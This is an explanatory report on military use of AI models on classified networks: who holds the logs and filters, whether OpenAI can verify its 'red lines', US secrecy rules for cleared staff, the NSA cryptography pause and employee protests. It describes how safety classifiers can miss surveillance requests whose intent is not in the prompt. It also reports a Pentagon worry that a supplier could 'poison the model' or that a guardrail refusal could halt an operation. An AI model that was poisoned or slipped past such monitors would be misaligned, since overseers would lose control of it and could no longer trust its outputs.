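When a model refuses less, its developer depends more on knowing how people use it. What the developer can see depends on who runs the machines and the safety systems. The table compares four arrangements. Most entries for customer hardware and air-gapped copies are inferences from who controls the machines.

| Route | Who holds the logs | Who can update filters | Who can suspend service | Which developer staff are cleared |
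|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government cloud with the developer's safety stack (OpenAI) | Not public | OpenAI, by its own account | OpenAI can end the contract for a breach; any power to cut off service at once is not public | Engineers and safety researchers |
| A partner's platform and cloud (Claude through Palantir and AWS) | The Pentagon or its contractors, not Anthropic | Anthropic, only with approval from the government and the cloud provider | The Pentagon or its contractors, not Anthropic | Some, but Anthropic cannot see prompts |
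| The customer's own hardware (OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos) | The laboratory | The laboratory, if OpenAI supplies a new version | The laboratory | Not public |
| Air-gapped copy (Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud) | The customer | The customer, if Google supplies a new version | The customer | Not public |

The partner route has the best evidence, because Anthropic had to describe it under oath. WIRED's *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes a court statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business. He wrote that "the technology simply does not function that way" and that the company's staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to change or disable a model during an operation.

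A Claude model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the government and the cloud provider must approve before it replaces the old one. Anthropic could therefore refuse to supply the next model but could not switch off the current one. The Pentagon nevertheless told the court that it was working with cloud companies to prevent Anthropic's leaders from making changes on their own.

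Anthropic could not read the prompts even though it had cleared staff, because neither the system nor the contract gave it access to them. In its complaint, the company wrote that the government had consistently granted its personnel the clearances they needed for classified work, and that these were still in place in March 2026.

When a model runs on the customer's own hardware, the developer is at least as dependent on what the customer chooses to share. Los Alamos could invite a cleared OpenAI engineer to look at a fault in o3, but she would see only what the laboratory showed her.

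With an air-gapped copy, the developer loses even an automatic signal that somebody is using the model. According to The Next Web, Google would not see the questions, the answers, or the decisions that followed from them. The Google employees who wrote to Pichai gave this as a reason to refuse all classified work, because harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They were right that Google could not stop a use, but their point about knowledge is slightly less firm, because a customer could agree to copy some records off the system and show them to people with clearance. Google would need that promise in its contract, and the reported terms don't include one.

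A company that knows which route its model takes to a government network can at least tell its staff what it cannot see there, without revealing a prompt or an operation. An engineer could then judge how much to trust a promise such as "we do not allow mass surveillance" when the model runs on that network.

### Can OpenAI verify its own limits?

OpenAI's three "red lines" for the Pentagon's use of its technology rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as rating citizens in a social credit system. OpenAI argues that other developers relied mainly on usage policies, while its own deployment will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". That criticism is fair for Claude Gov, where Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. But whether OpenAI can verify compliance depends on what cloud-only deployment,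 classifiers and security-cleared staff can do.

Supplying a model only through the cloud makes it harder to build into a weapon, but doesn't restrict what an analyst may ask it. A cloud model is well suited to mass surveillance, because the records are already in a data centre and answers aren't needed within a fraction of a second.

A classifier is usually a smaller model that reads prompts and answers, then flags or blocks those that fit a forbidden category. It would probably catch an officer's request for a list of every American who had attended a protest. But if an analyst uploads 10,000 phone records and asks which numbers are in regular contact, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the numbers belong to Americans or whether a court approved the collection. OpenAI's contract bans only intentional surveillance of Americans, and the analyst's intention may not appear in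 the prompt.

Weapons raise the same problem. A request to rank twenty buildings by military importance looks identical whether an officer will check each one before a strike or a machine will attack them in order. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need to know how the answer was used.

OpenAI would also need to see what the classifiers flag. It says it runs and updates them, but it has not published whether their alerts reach its staff, or whether anyone may read the conversation behind an alert. Claude Gov's monitor shows that a developer can supply a safeguard and still not see its results. To update a classifier well, OpenAI would also need examples of what the classifier had missed. If its cleared researchers can read those examples on the classified network, they see much of how the military uses the model, but if they test only on invented prompts, they may never learn about the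 requests that get through.

OpenAI promises that cleared engineers will help the government and that safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop". It says the researchers will help improve its systems over time, which sounds more like maintenance than approval of particular uses. An engineer whose job is to get a military command's software working is badly placed to police that command. She may also see nothing of what other commands do, because need-to-know rules apply to her too.

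Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, according to a press report summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon announced that it was cutting ties with his company, so he was hardly neutral. He probably went too far, because a classifier that catches only blunt requests still catches something, and OpenAI may well detect some violations that Anthropic would have missed. But the word "verify" implies that OpenAI would know if a violation had happened, which is a much stronger claim. The redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract might contain the missing rules on access, but its staff cannot judge the claim from text they cannot read.

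### The question about Venezuela

In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that they used Claude during the operation through Anthropic's business partner Palantir, according to Scientific American. An executive at Anthropic, which trained the model, had to ask Palantir whether the raid had involved Anthropic's technology.

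Anthropic called the enquiry routine and denied that it was meant to signal disapproval, but the Pentagon and Palantir saw it as a possible threat to their access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael said on a podcast he had wondered what would happen in the next such operation if "this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". He raised this with Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how heavily they depended on a single supplier.

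Two months later, Michael used the question as evidence against Anthropic. In his memo recommending the supply chain designation, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders had made their "hostile posture" worse by questioning a use of Claude during active operations, which he described as "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's existing terms. This appears to be the same episode, though the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not name the operation. The court noted that the government's record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, about law or morality, or about something else.

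A developer has good commercial reasons to ask about an operation. If Claude had misread a document during the raid, Anthropic would have needed to know to fix the next model. The Pentagon's suspicion is also understandable, because the two sides were negotiating over limits at the time, and a supplier that asks about one operation may be deciding whether to support another. But the government went well beyond suspicion when it used the question to justify a ban. Any developer that has to ask because it can't see the logs now has a reason to keep quiet.

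### The strike on the Iranian school

Biddle recounts that Amodei, asked about the strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, said he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools. An Anthropic engineer therefore could not have learned from him whether her work had contributed to the children's deaths. His answer is consistent with the evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit about what the company could see, but it is not evidence for or against Claude having played a part in the strike.

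Prompt logs might not have been enough to answer her, either. Scientific American described Claude as sitting "on top" of other military software, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. It turns large amounts of data into summaries for people to read. If it had summarised reports about a district of the city a week before the strike, an investigator would have to trace that summary through the documents and meetings that led to the final list of targets to find out whether it affected the list. The military holds those records, and no developer would have them even if it could read every prompt.

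The engineer's question therefore has two parts. A log could show whether anyone had asked Claude about the school or the area around it, but only a military investigation could establish whether the answer influenced the strike.

### Why the Pentagon wants no supplier able to interrupt an operation

The Pentagon's basic argument is that a supplier might withdraw a model while soldiers depend on it. It told the court that it need not tolerate a risk to critical systems "at pivotal moments for national defense". According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic might withdraw its model at any time because of its "ideological" views on AI safety. Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model", such as by training it to invent facts or ignore instructions.

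The principle is sound. If a planner is using a model to track threats to a rescue helicopter, an executive in San Francisco should not be able to turn the model off because she dislikes the mission. A filter could accidentally do the same damage by misclassifying the planner's question as forbidden. As a remedy, Michael preferred having several suppliers, all on the same terms, so that the military could switch models if one failed.

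The argument was much weaker when applied to Anthropic, which could not turn Claude off. One appeal judge said at the May hearing that they did "not see any evidence of maliciousness", though the court later upheld the designation. Anthropic had also offered, on 4 March, to write the Pentagon's principle into the contract by stating that the licence gave the company no right to "control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making".

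The same argument makes it unclear why the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI has "full discretion" over its safety stack, as it wrote, it can presumably set a classifier to block a prompt in the middle of an operation, which is very close to what Michael said he feared after the Venezuela raid. Perhaps the classifiers on classified networks only record what they find, as Claude Gov's monitor did, or the Pentagon can override them. In either case, OpenAI has less control than its announcement suggests. Or perhaps the Pentagon simply trusted OpenAI more, in which case it objected to the particular supplier more than to the power to interrupt.

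A developer can know how the military used its model without being able to stop that use. A cleared employee who read the logs a month after an operation would be too late to interrupt it. She might object to the next one, but the Pentagon would have time to move the work to another supplier.

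## What do secrecy rules stop employees from knowing?

Secrecy rules stop uncleared employees from learning what a model does on a classified network, including users' prompts, the model's outputs and the operations it supports. The rules generally don't stop a company from telling staff that it has a classified contract, what the work broadly involves or how much the government will pay. Other facts, such as the model version and the terms of use, may be secret under some contracts but not others.

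Several rules apply to a cleared engineer who reads a command's prompt logs. A presidential order governs his access to secrets, a federal regulation binds his employer, and documents attached to the contract specify which facts are secret. He has also signed a personal nondisclosure agreement backed by criminal law.

### Conditions of access and limits on classification

Under Obama's Executive Order 13526, people can access classified information only if they have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. An employee's rank does not meet any of these conditions, and neither does wanting to know whether their work contributed to a strike.

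The order bars officials from classifying information "in order to" conceal "violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", so whether they break this rule depends on their purpose. Suppose an analyst used a model to search Americans' messages without a legally required warrant. An official who marked the search logs Secret to hide the breach would violate the order. But if the logs also showed how the agency intercepts messages, the official could properly classify them to protect that method, and the evidence of the breach would stay secret too. An employee without a clearance would have no way to tell which reason the official had.

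She also could not formally dispute the decision, because the order allows only "authorized holders" of the information to do so. However, eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, in the online US federal regulations, lets a company such as her employer object in writing that the government has classified something "improperly or unnecessarily". If the contracting agency does not answer within 60 days, the company can ask its security regulator for help, and after 120 days without a response it can appeal to a panel of senior officials from several departments. The company must keep the information secret in the meantime. A developer could use this procedure to ask whether a bare count of model failures, for example, had to be Secret.

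Classification also has a time limit. Officials must normally choose a date or event for declassification, usually within ten years and at most 25, with exceptions for human sources and the design of weapons of mass destruction. Officials can later extend the classification. An engineer who is 30 today might be 55 before the government declassifies a log of how the military used her model, and declassification would not by itself permit anyone to publish it.

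### What binds the company

Companies must follow eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), often called the industrial security rule, under any "contract, license, agreement, or grant" that requires access to classified information. The rule therefore covers developers working under other transaction agreements, even though those agreements are exempt from most procurement rules.

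The regulation calls such a deal a "classified contract" even when the document itself is unclassified. Employees who hear that a contract is classified should ask whether its text is classified or only the work done under it.

According to the eCFR text on disclosure, a company may share classified information with cleared employees only when they need it for tasks "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract". Someone who repairs the model on the classified network may qualify to receive it. A colleague who reviews the company's projects for ethical problems probably would not, unless the contract made that review part of the work.

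A company also cannot avoid these limits by getting every employee a security clearance. It must determine that an employee's access to classified information is essential before it requests a clearance, and it must keep requests to the minimum the work needs. The regulation specifically forbids building up "a cache of cleared employees".

### Why a manager cannot waive the rules

If a sentence about how a military command used a company's model is classified, the company's head of research can't approve its release to her team, because only authorised government officials can classify or declassify information. The contracting agency has "exclusive responsibility" for classification guidance. Even after a document's marked declassification date has passed, the company must ask the agency before treating it as declassified.

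The executive order lets agencies waive the need-to-know condition for historical researchers, former presidents and vice-presidents, and some of their former senior appointees. In an emergency, an agency may also give secrets to an otherwise ineligible person to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Agencies, not contractors, make both decisions.

Seniority does little to give an employee access to classified information. A cleared company's senior management official, its security officer and the official who guards against insider threats must all hold clearances. The company can formally exclude some other executives from classified information, though directors have separate rules. Even a cleared chief executive needs a work-related reason to read a particular prompt, so a junior engineer assigned to the system may be allowed to see material that the chief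 executive is not. The company also needs the responsible agency's authorisation to show classified information to lawyers it hires solely for a court case.

The industrial security rule does not limit an agency's power to give access to anyone it chooses under other rules. An agency could therefore give access to someone staff trusted, if that person met the order's conditions, but the company could not do so on its own authority.

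Secrecy rules also still apply after a leak. When newspapers reported that US forces had used Claude in the Venezuela raid, an uncleared Anthropic engineer could read and discuss the story, but a cleared colleague who knew from classified records whether it was true could not confirm or deny it to her. If an employee downloads improperly released classified material, the company must notify its security regulator.

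### The security form and the classification guide

The contracting agency lists the secret facts in a particular AI contract on a form called the DD 254, the contract security classification specification. Neither the executive order nor the regulation lists them. The Department of Defense (2014) describes a completed form, with its attachments, as the "principal authorized means" of giving a contractor classification guidance. The form or its equivalent must identify "the specific elements of classified information" that need protection.

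The details are often in a separate classification guide, which lists the facts about a subject that must be classified, at what level and for how long. A guide for an AI system might leave the model's name unclassified but make its error rate on intercepted messages Secret for ten years. A cleared employee who writes a report about those errors must then mark it Secret, applying a decision the government has already made.

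The regulation allows companies, if their security regulator agrees, to "advise and assist" in drafting and revising the form. A developer could ask the agency to mark the model version or the number of serious failures as unclassified before work begins. The agency could refuse, but the request would take little effort and would show staff that the company had tried.

### What binds the individual

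Before seeing anything classified, employees must sign a nondisclosure agreement, normally the U.S. government's *Standard Form 312*. Their main promise is to "never divulge classified information" to anyone unless they have verified that the government has authorised that person to receive it, or have written authorisation from the responsible agency. The agreement is with the government, so their employer can't release them from it, and their duty continues after they change jobs. If an employee refuses to sign, the company must deny them access and report the refusal.

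FAS's *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* reported in 2013, when the intelligence director revised the form, that nearly five million cleared people had to sign it. The revision added language preserving whistleblower rights already in law.

Breaking the agreement can cost an employee his clearance, and with it any job that requires one. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure and can claim money he earns from it, such as a book advance. Criminal penalties are separate. The government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* reprints the main statutes for people about to sign:

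| Law | Conduct most relevant here | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. § 793 | Wilfully giving national defence information to someone "not entitled to receive it" | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. § 794 | Giving defence information to a foreign government with intent or reason to believe it will harm the US or help that government | Life; death in some cases |
| 18 U.S.C. § 798 | Knowingly disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence | 10 years |
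| 18 U.S.C. § 1924 | Knowingly removing classified material to keep it in an unauthorised place | 5 years |

A cleared engineer who deliberately told an uncleared colleague which building a command planned to strike could be committing a crime under section 793, even if both worked on the model and neither told anyone else.

Section 793 dates from 1917, before the modern classification system, and protects information "relating to the national defense" whether or not it is marked classified. A Secret marking does, however, help prosecutors show that the information was sensitive and that the defendant knew it. The section also covers people who possess such information without authorisation and wilfully pass it on. The uncleared colleague would therefore take a legal risk by repeating what she had heard, although prosecutors have rarely charged people who never had authorised access.

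### Foreign staff and teams in London

Citizenship rules exclude many employees before anyone considers what they need to know. People who are not US citizens do not qualify for a security clearance, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees most cleared contractors. This includes permanent residents, so a Canadian who has worked on a model in San Francisco for ten years can't get a clearance unless she becomes a citizen.

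The government can grant a non-citizen a Limited Access Authorization only when a particular contract urgently needs the person's "unique or unusual skills or expertise" and no suitable US citizen is readily available. The authorization goes no higher than Secret, covers one programme or project, and ends when that work ends. It excludes intelligence information and communications security, the protection of government communications. The Canadian engineer might get permission to fix a fault in a logistics system, but not to read an analyst's question about intercepted messages.

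Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research organisation, has its headquarters in London, and a company can hold a US facility clearance only if it exists under US law and is located in the United States or its territories. DeepMind's British researchers can help build a Gemini model that a US company then supplies to the Pentagon, but that work gives them no right to learn about the model's classified use. Google may give classified information to a foreign person only if the contract provides for it and the responsible US agency authorises the release in writing.

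A British security clearance does not replace that authorisation. An American in the London office could hold a US clearance if her job required one, but she couldn't open the files at her desk. The company may send classified material abroad only to a US government site, and only if the classified contract or a written authorisation allows it.

These rules apply only to classified information. Unless another restriction applies, a researcher in London can learn an unclassified contract term as easily as one in California. Export controls cover some unclassified technical data, and showing that data to a foreign colleague can count as an export even inside a US office. But those controls give a company little reason to withhold a plain description of the contract's purpose.

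### Ten facts about one contract

In a hypothetical deal, a developer agrees to supply a model to a Pentagon command for $80 million, and analysts will use it on a Secret network to track ships suspected of carrying weapons. The contract's DD 254 and classification guide would determine the actual boundary, but the rules would usually sort ten facts about the deal roughly as follows.

| Fact | Example | Likely status |
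|---|---|---|
| Existence | The developer has a contract for classified work | Usually public |
| Agency | The customer is a Pentagon command | Usually public |
| Value | $80 million in total | Usually public |
| Purpose | Maritime analysis | Usually public in general terms |
| Terms of use | The wording of a limit on surveillance | Decided by the contract or guide |
| Model version | Which government version the command runs | Decided by the contract or guide |
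| Test results | The model misses one suspicious ship in twelve | Decided by the contract or guide |
| Prompts | A request to list ships that changed course on Tuesday | Normally classified |
| Targets | The ship the command plans to board | Normally classified |
| Incidents | The model confused two ships and troops boarded the wrong one | Normally classified |

The regulation directly supports treating most of the public group as public. Unless the agency specifically forbids it, a contractor can announce without approval that it has received a contract, along with the contract's general subject, type and total value. Announcing the value requires approval if it would reveal the level of effort in a sensitive research area or the quantity of certain classified weapons. The regulation's list of what contractors can announce does not mention the customer's name. The Pentagon often announces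 its AI suppliers itself, but an intelligence agency might want its name left out.

Secrecy varies much more in the middle group. OpenAI published some terms of its classified agreement, while the Pentagon blacked out others. Los Alamos named o3 as the model on its classified supercomputer, but another customer might fear that naming the version would help an enemy work out how to deceive the model. The sensitivity of test results depends heavily on the test. Smugglers could learn how to escape notice from a score on the command's own ship reports, whereas a public benchmark score reveals nothing about the command. The executive order allows officials to classify "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems related to national security.

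Some prompts on a Secret network contain no classified information. An analyst might ask the model to shorten a notice about parking, for example. But someone with the right authority would have to review that prompt before it could leave the network, and nobody is likely to review thousands of such prompts just so the AI company's employees can see them.

Incidents are the hardest to classify sensibly. The identity of the wrongly boarded ship, and when and where it was boarded, could reveal an operation, but saying that the model contributed to one serious error that year might reveal very little. The agency could declare the annual number of serious errors unclassified and keep the details secret. It could also argue that even the number would help an enemy judge how far US forces relied on the model, and that argument would be stronger if the number were combined with the model's version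 and the command's location.

### What companies withhold by choice

A developer may keep the top seven facts in the table from its staff even where no secrecy rule requires it. It might regard the price as commercially sensitive, because its next customer would ask for the same discount. Its method of training the government version to refuse less could be a trade secret. It may also keep the terms of use private because staff would object to them.

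Contracts can add further duties. The industrial security rule requires the government to review unclassified information about a classified contract, except for the exempt facts, before the contractor gives it "to the public". A standard Pentagon clause, with some exceptions, forbids contractors to release unclassified contract information outside their organisation without approval. Other transaction agreements include such a clause only if the two sides write it in.

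Both restrictions concern people outside the company. By themselves, they don't prevent a developer from showing an unclassified clause to its own engineers, though a separate agreement or the controls on sensitive unclassified information might. A security officer might reasonably worry that a message to 5,000 employees would quickly reach a reporter. The company could still tell its staff whether the agency had prohibited disclosure or management had decided against it.

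### The NSA and research that companies do on their own

It is harder to tell what is classified when a company makes a sensitive discovery without using government secrets. Under the industrial security rule, information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract can generally be classified only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received and if the government at least partly owns the new information, controls it or had it produced. Nuclear weapons data is an exception, because the Department of Energy can classify some of it even when it comes from private research.

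The rule has no such exception for cryptography, the mathematics used to protect data. The executive order allows officials to classify information about cryptology, but not because of its subject alone. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) publicly described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a shared key. Neither finding affected systems in use.

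Later research became much less public. On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA had made the request several weeks earlier. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traced the private discussions back to the summer and compared them to "a secret regulatory regime".

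In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact discovery dates. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

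The statement neither confirmed the NSA's request nor announced a pause. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the agency's request. Its two anonymous sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering whether to require clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit commercial users' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and give itself a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

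A request does not make a finding classified. If Anthropic's researchers found a weakness using only public mathematics and the company's own model, the industrial security rule would give the NSA no obvious basis for classifying the finding. The company could still restrict it voluntarily, and an employee outside the small team would then know as little as if the government had classified it.

Working closely with the NSA could also make the small team's results eligible for classification. If NSA mathematicians gave the team a classified hint about which line of attack to try, a result that incorporated the hint and that the team produced partly for the government could meet both conditions. Geo News quoted no official threatening to classify such work, but one source said that some non-American cryptographers could find their own work classified and lose access to it.

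OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide that it should determine "who sees what when". The security researcher Christopher Soghoian objected that foreign companies would do the same research and that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". His argument is strong against permanent secrecy but weaker against a short delay. OpenAI and Anthropic are moving their own systems to the newer cryptography by mid-2027, and keeping an attack secret until then would protect data that is still vulnerable.

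That is a good reason to restrict knowledge of the attack itself to a small team. Before December, even disclosing the NSA's request could have alerted an adversary that the companies had found something. Now that the government and both companies have acknowledged the weaknesses, telling the rest of the staff whether they are under a legal order or a voluntary pause would reveal much less.

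## What have uncleared staff found out, and what have they asked for?

Uncleared staff have learned about their employers' classified contracts mainly from news reports, company announcements and one another. They have found out which deals exist and some of the terms, but those who have spoken out do not claim to know what the military did with their models. Most asked their employers to refuse military work or limit it, and a few asked for more openness. OpenAI tightened its contract within days of the protests, while Google has not announced any change to its own.

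### How staff heard about the deals

OpenAI's staff could at least read the clauses their company published from its February deal, while Google's staff had to follow their company's negotiations in the press. On 26 February Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, warned colleagues on an internal discussion channel about reports that Google was close to allowing "all lawful use" of its Gemini models on classified networks. More than 125 people reacted to his message with a heart. Turner says senior managers spent March assuring him that Google would not accept such terms.

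Google signed its Pentagon deal on 27 April. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner writes that he found out at 11:45 p.m. from a group on the messaging app Signal, and that Google never announced the deal internally. An anonymous DeepMind researcher gave Nolan (2026) a similar account in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The researcher said that a week after the signing, many staff still did not know about the deal, and some had not heard of the letter opposing it. Both were critics of the deal, but Google did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. By then the Pentagon had publicly named Google as a supplier, so secrecy rules cannot explain why Google had not told its employees.

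Google's staff also had fewer ways to share information with each other. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Project Maven, said the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. That year, protests had led Google to drop Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. Turner believed Google disapproved of organising in large channels, so he noted who had reacted to his message and approached them privately.

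Managers' reassurances could mislead staff. Turner says managers told them the Pentagon would get only "API access", meaning it would send requests to Gemini through a software interface. With an ordinary commercial API, those requests go to the developer's own servers, where the developer can check them for abuse. Turner guessed that Google would instead install servers inside a closed government network and see none of the requests. He was probably right, because the Pentagon's rules cut classified networks off from commercial systems. An employee who understood "API access" in its usual sense would have believed that Google could watch for misuse.

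### The letter to Pichai

More than 600 employees signed the letter that reached Sundar Pichai on 27 April. They worked at DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The Next Web reported that they included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures.

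The signatories wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They felt that working so closely on the technology made them responsible for preventing its most unethical uses. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that they also warned of "irreparable damage" to Google's reputation and business. They argued that rejecting all classified work was "the only way to guarantee" that Google did not become associated with such harms.

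Their reasoning depends on whether Google can see what happens on a classified network. If it can't, its staff cannot check a promise about any particular use there. A total ban would then be the only limit that uncleared staff could hope to monitor themselves, because they can check whether Google does classified work at all, at least after a contract becomes public.

Refusing every classified contract is also a very blunt limit. It would stop Gemini from helping to kill civilians, but also from translating an intercepted threat against an embassy. Turner thought it was the wrong place to draw the line, but he signed because he preferred it to no line at all. A refusal also guarantees only that Google isn't involved. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply classified networks, so a refusal by Google might have changed which model the Pentagon used without preventing any of the harms.

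The employees described the negotiations as "ongoing", but Common Dreams reported that Google signed the deal that same Monday. Staff could have written sooner if they had known the timetable, though an earlier petition to one of Google's most senior scientists had not stopped the deal either.

### Petitions, a court brief and resignations

| Date in 2026 | Action | Aim | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
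| Late February | About 250 Google AI staff petition Jeff Dean | Keep limits like Anthropic's | Dean backs Anthropic in court; Google signs without binding limits |
| February and March | OpenAI staff protest | Oppose the new Pentagon deal | OpenAI announces stronger surveillance terms on 2 March |
| 9 March | Google and OpenAI staff sign a court brief | Support Anthropic against the Pentagon | A California judge blocks the government's measures on 26 March |
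| 27 April | More than 600 Google staff write to Pichai | Refuse all classified work | Google signs the same day |
| May onwards | DeepMind's London staff seek union recognition | Gain a right to refuse work on ethical grounds | Google declines voluntary recognition; a vote is due |
| 9 June | Turner leaves DeepMind | Protest against the deal | No announced change to the contract |
| October | Sofia Liguori resigns from DeepMind | Protest against military contracts | DeepMind considers changing its employment terms |

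Jeff Dean was Google's chief scientist and helped lead the Gemini project. In 2018 he had pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner judged that Google could easily withstand the loss of 100 engineers but not the loss of Dean. He collected the petition's signatures in a day or two to show Dean that colleagues would support him.

Dean took a public risk by signing the brief for Anthropic. Turner also wanted him to threaten to resign, and infers from the lack of any binding limit in the contract that he never did. That inference is shaky, because Dean could have made the threat privately without winning a limit. He left Google in August and has not publicly connected his departure with the Pentagon.

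The brief was an amicus brief, which people outside a lawsuit submit to the court. Its signatories, eighteen of them from DeepMind, worked for Anthropic's competitors and told the court that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. They needed no classified information because they were giving an expert opinion about how AI models behave. Anthropic won the early ruling in California, but its case depended on arguments about retaliation, fair process and the wording of a statute, so it might well have won without the brief.

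The brief may have had more effect on the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the brief reminded officials of the Maven protests and made some of them worry that Google would withdraw again. Turner thinks this worry contributed to the Pentagon's hesitation over a deal with Google. If so, the staff gained influence by making their employer look unreliable, which was risky so soon after the Pentagon had punished Anthropic.

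At least one senior OpenAI employee resigned over the company's deal. Sam Altman apologised for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security at Google, resigned over Google's contract and said management had "lost its moral compass".

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the April deal, using a mixture of sick leave and holiday. She resigned six months later with a letter urging colleagues to "stay human". Besides the Pentagon deal, she objected to Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply cloud and AI services to Israel, and had come to believe that the race to build general-purpose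 AI would do more harm than good. With these other objections, she might not have stayed even if she had known more about the Pentagon's prompts.

### The DeepMind union

In May, DeepMind staff in the Communication Workers Union voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would let the union negotiate for them. One aim was to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using their technology (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service. If the talks failed, the union and its partner Unite could turn to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can require an employer to recognise a union (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

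At the start of December, about 1,200 London employees were due to vote soon, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Organisers want an agreement that lets staff refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that could help governments kill indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. Management says a union may bargain only over pay, hours and holiday. British law largely supports management, because compulsory recognition covers only those subjects unless the two sides agree to add others, so the organisers could win the vote and still need Google's consent to bargain over military work.

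A right to refuse would also be hard to use without information. Suppose an engineer improves how Gemini handles Arabic dialects. Schoolchildren, translators and an intelligence analyst might all use her work through the same model, and none of her tasks would be labeled "military". She could refuse to help tune a government version if she knew that was her task, but she would have to stop working on Gemini altogether, much as Liguori did, to avoid contributing to the general model.

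Liguori argues that staff still have leverage, because AI models need constant maintenance and the companies could not withstand a strike. Laura Nolan thinks tech workers have less leverage than in 2018, after years of layoffs and with managers hoping that AI can replace engineers. Both may be right, since DeepMind's leading researchers are hard to replace but most petition signers are not.

### Where pressure worked

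OpenAI's critics could quote the published surveillance clauses, and the company announced tighter wording within days. People could find the gaps in the first version without seeing any prompts or knowing about any operations.

When Liguori resigned, she published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which contained a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, described growing frustration in London with these terms. DeepMind is now considering changing the clause in existing contracts, according to Steinhorn, whose newsletter belongs to The Worker Agency, an advocacy firm sympathetic to unions. DeepMind has not yet made the change, but it appears more willing to revise this public clause than a military contract that few of its employees have seen.

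These are only two cases, and they differed in other ways. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to respond, because it faced customer boycotts and had signed on the same day the government punished Anthropic. Google's deal came two months later and attracted less attention. Some of its terms leaked, and critics quickly pointed out that the limits were not binding, but Google did not change them. Public wording seems to help staff make specific demands, but the company can still refuse.

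### The argument from democratic authority

Voters choose the government that decides how to defend the country, and Congress and the courts can restrain it. Google's engineers are not elected, and many of DeepMind's London researchers cannot vote in US elections. If they could decide which military operations got the best software, a few thousand specialists would have a power over national defence that voters had not given them. People who welcome that power in this case might object if a workforce with different politics cut off a government they supported because it was arming Ukraine.

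Secrecy also protects people. If 5,000 employees knew which ship a command was about to board, one careless message could warn the crew and get soldiers killed. And nobody has to work at Google. A woman who filled shells in a wartime factory never learned where they landed, and few people would say her employer owed her an answer. An AI researcher can find another job far more easily than she could.

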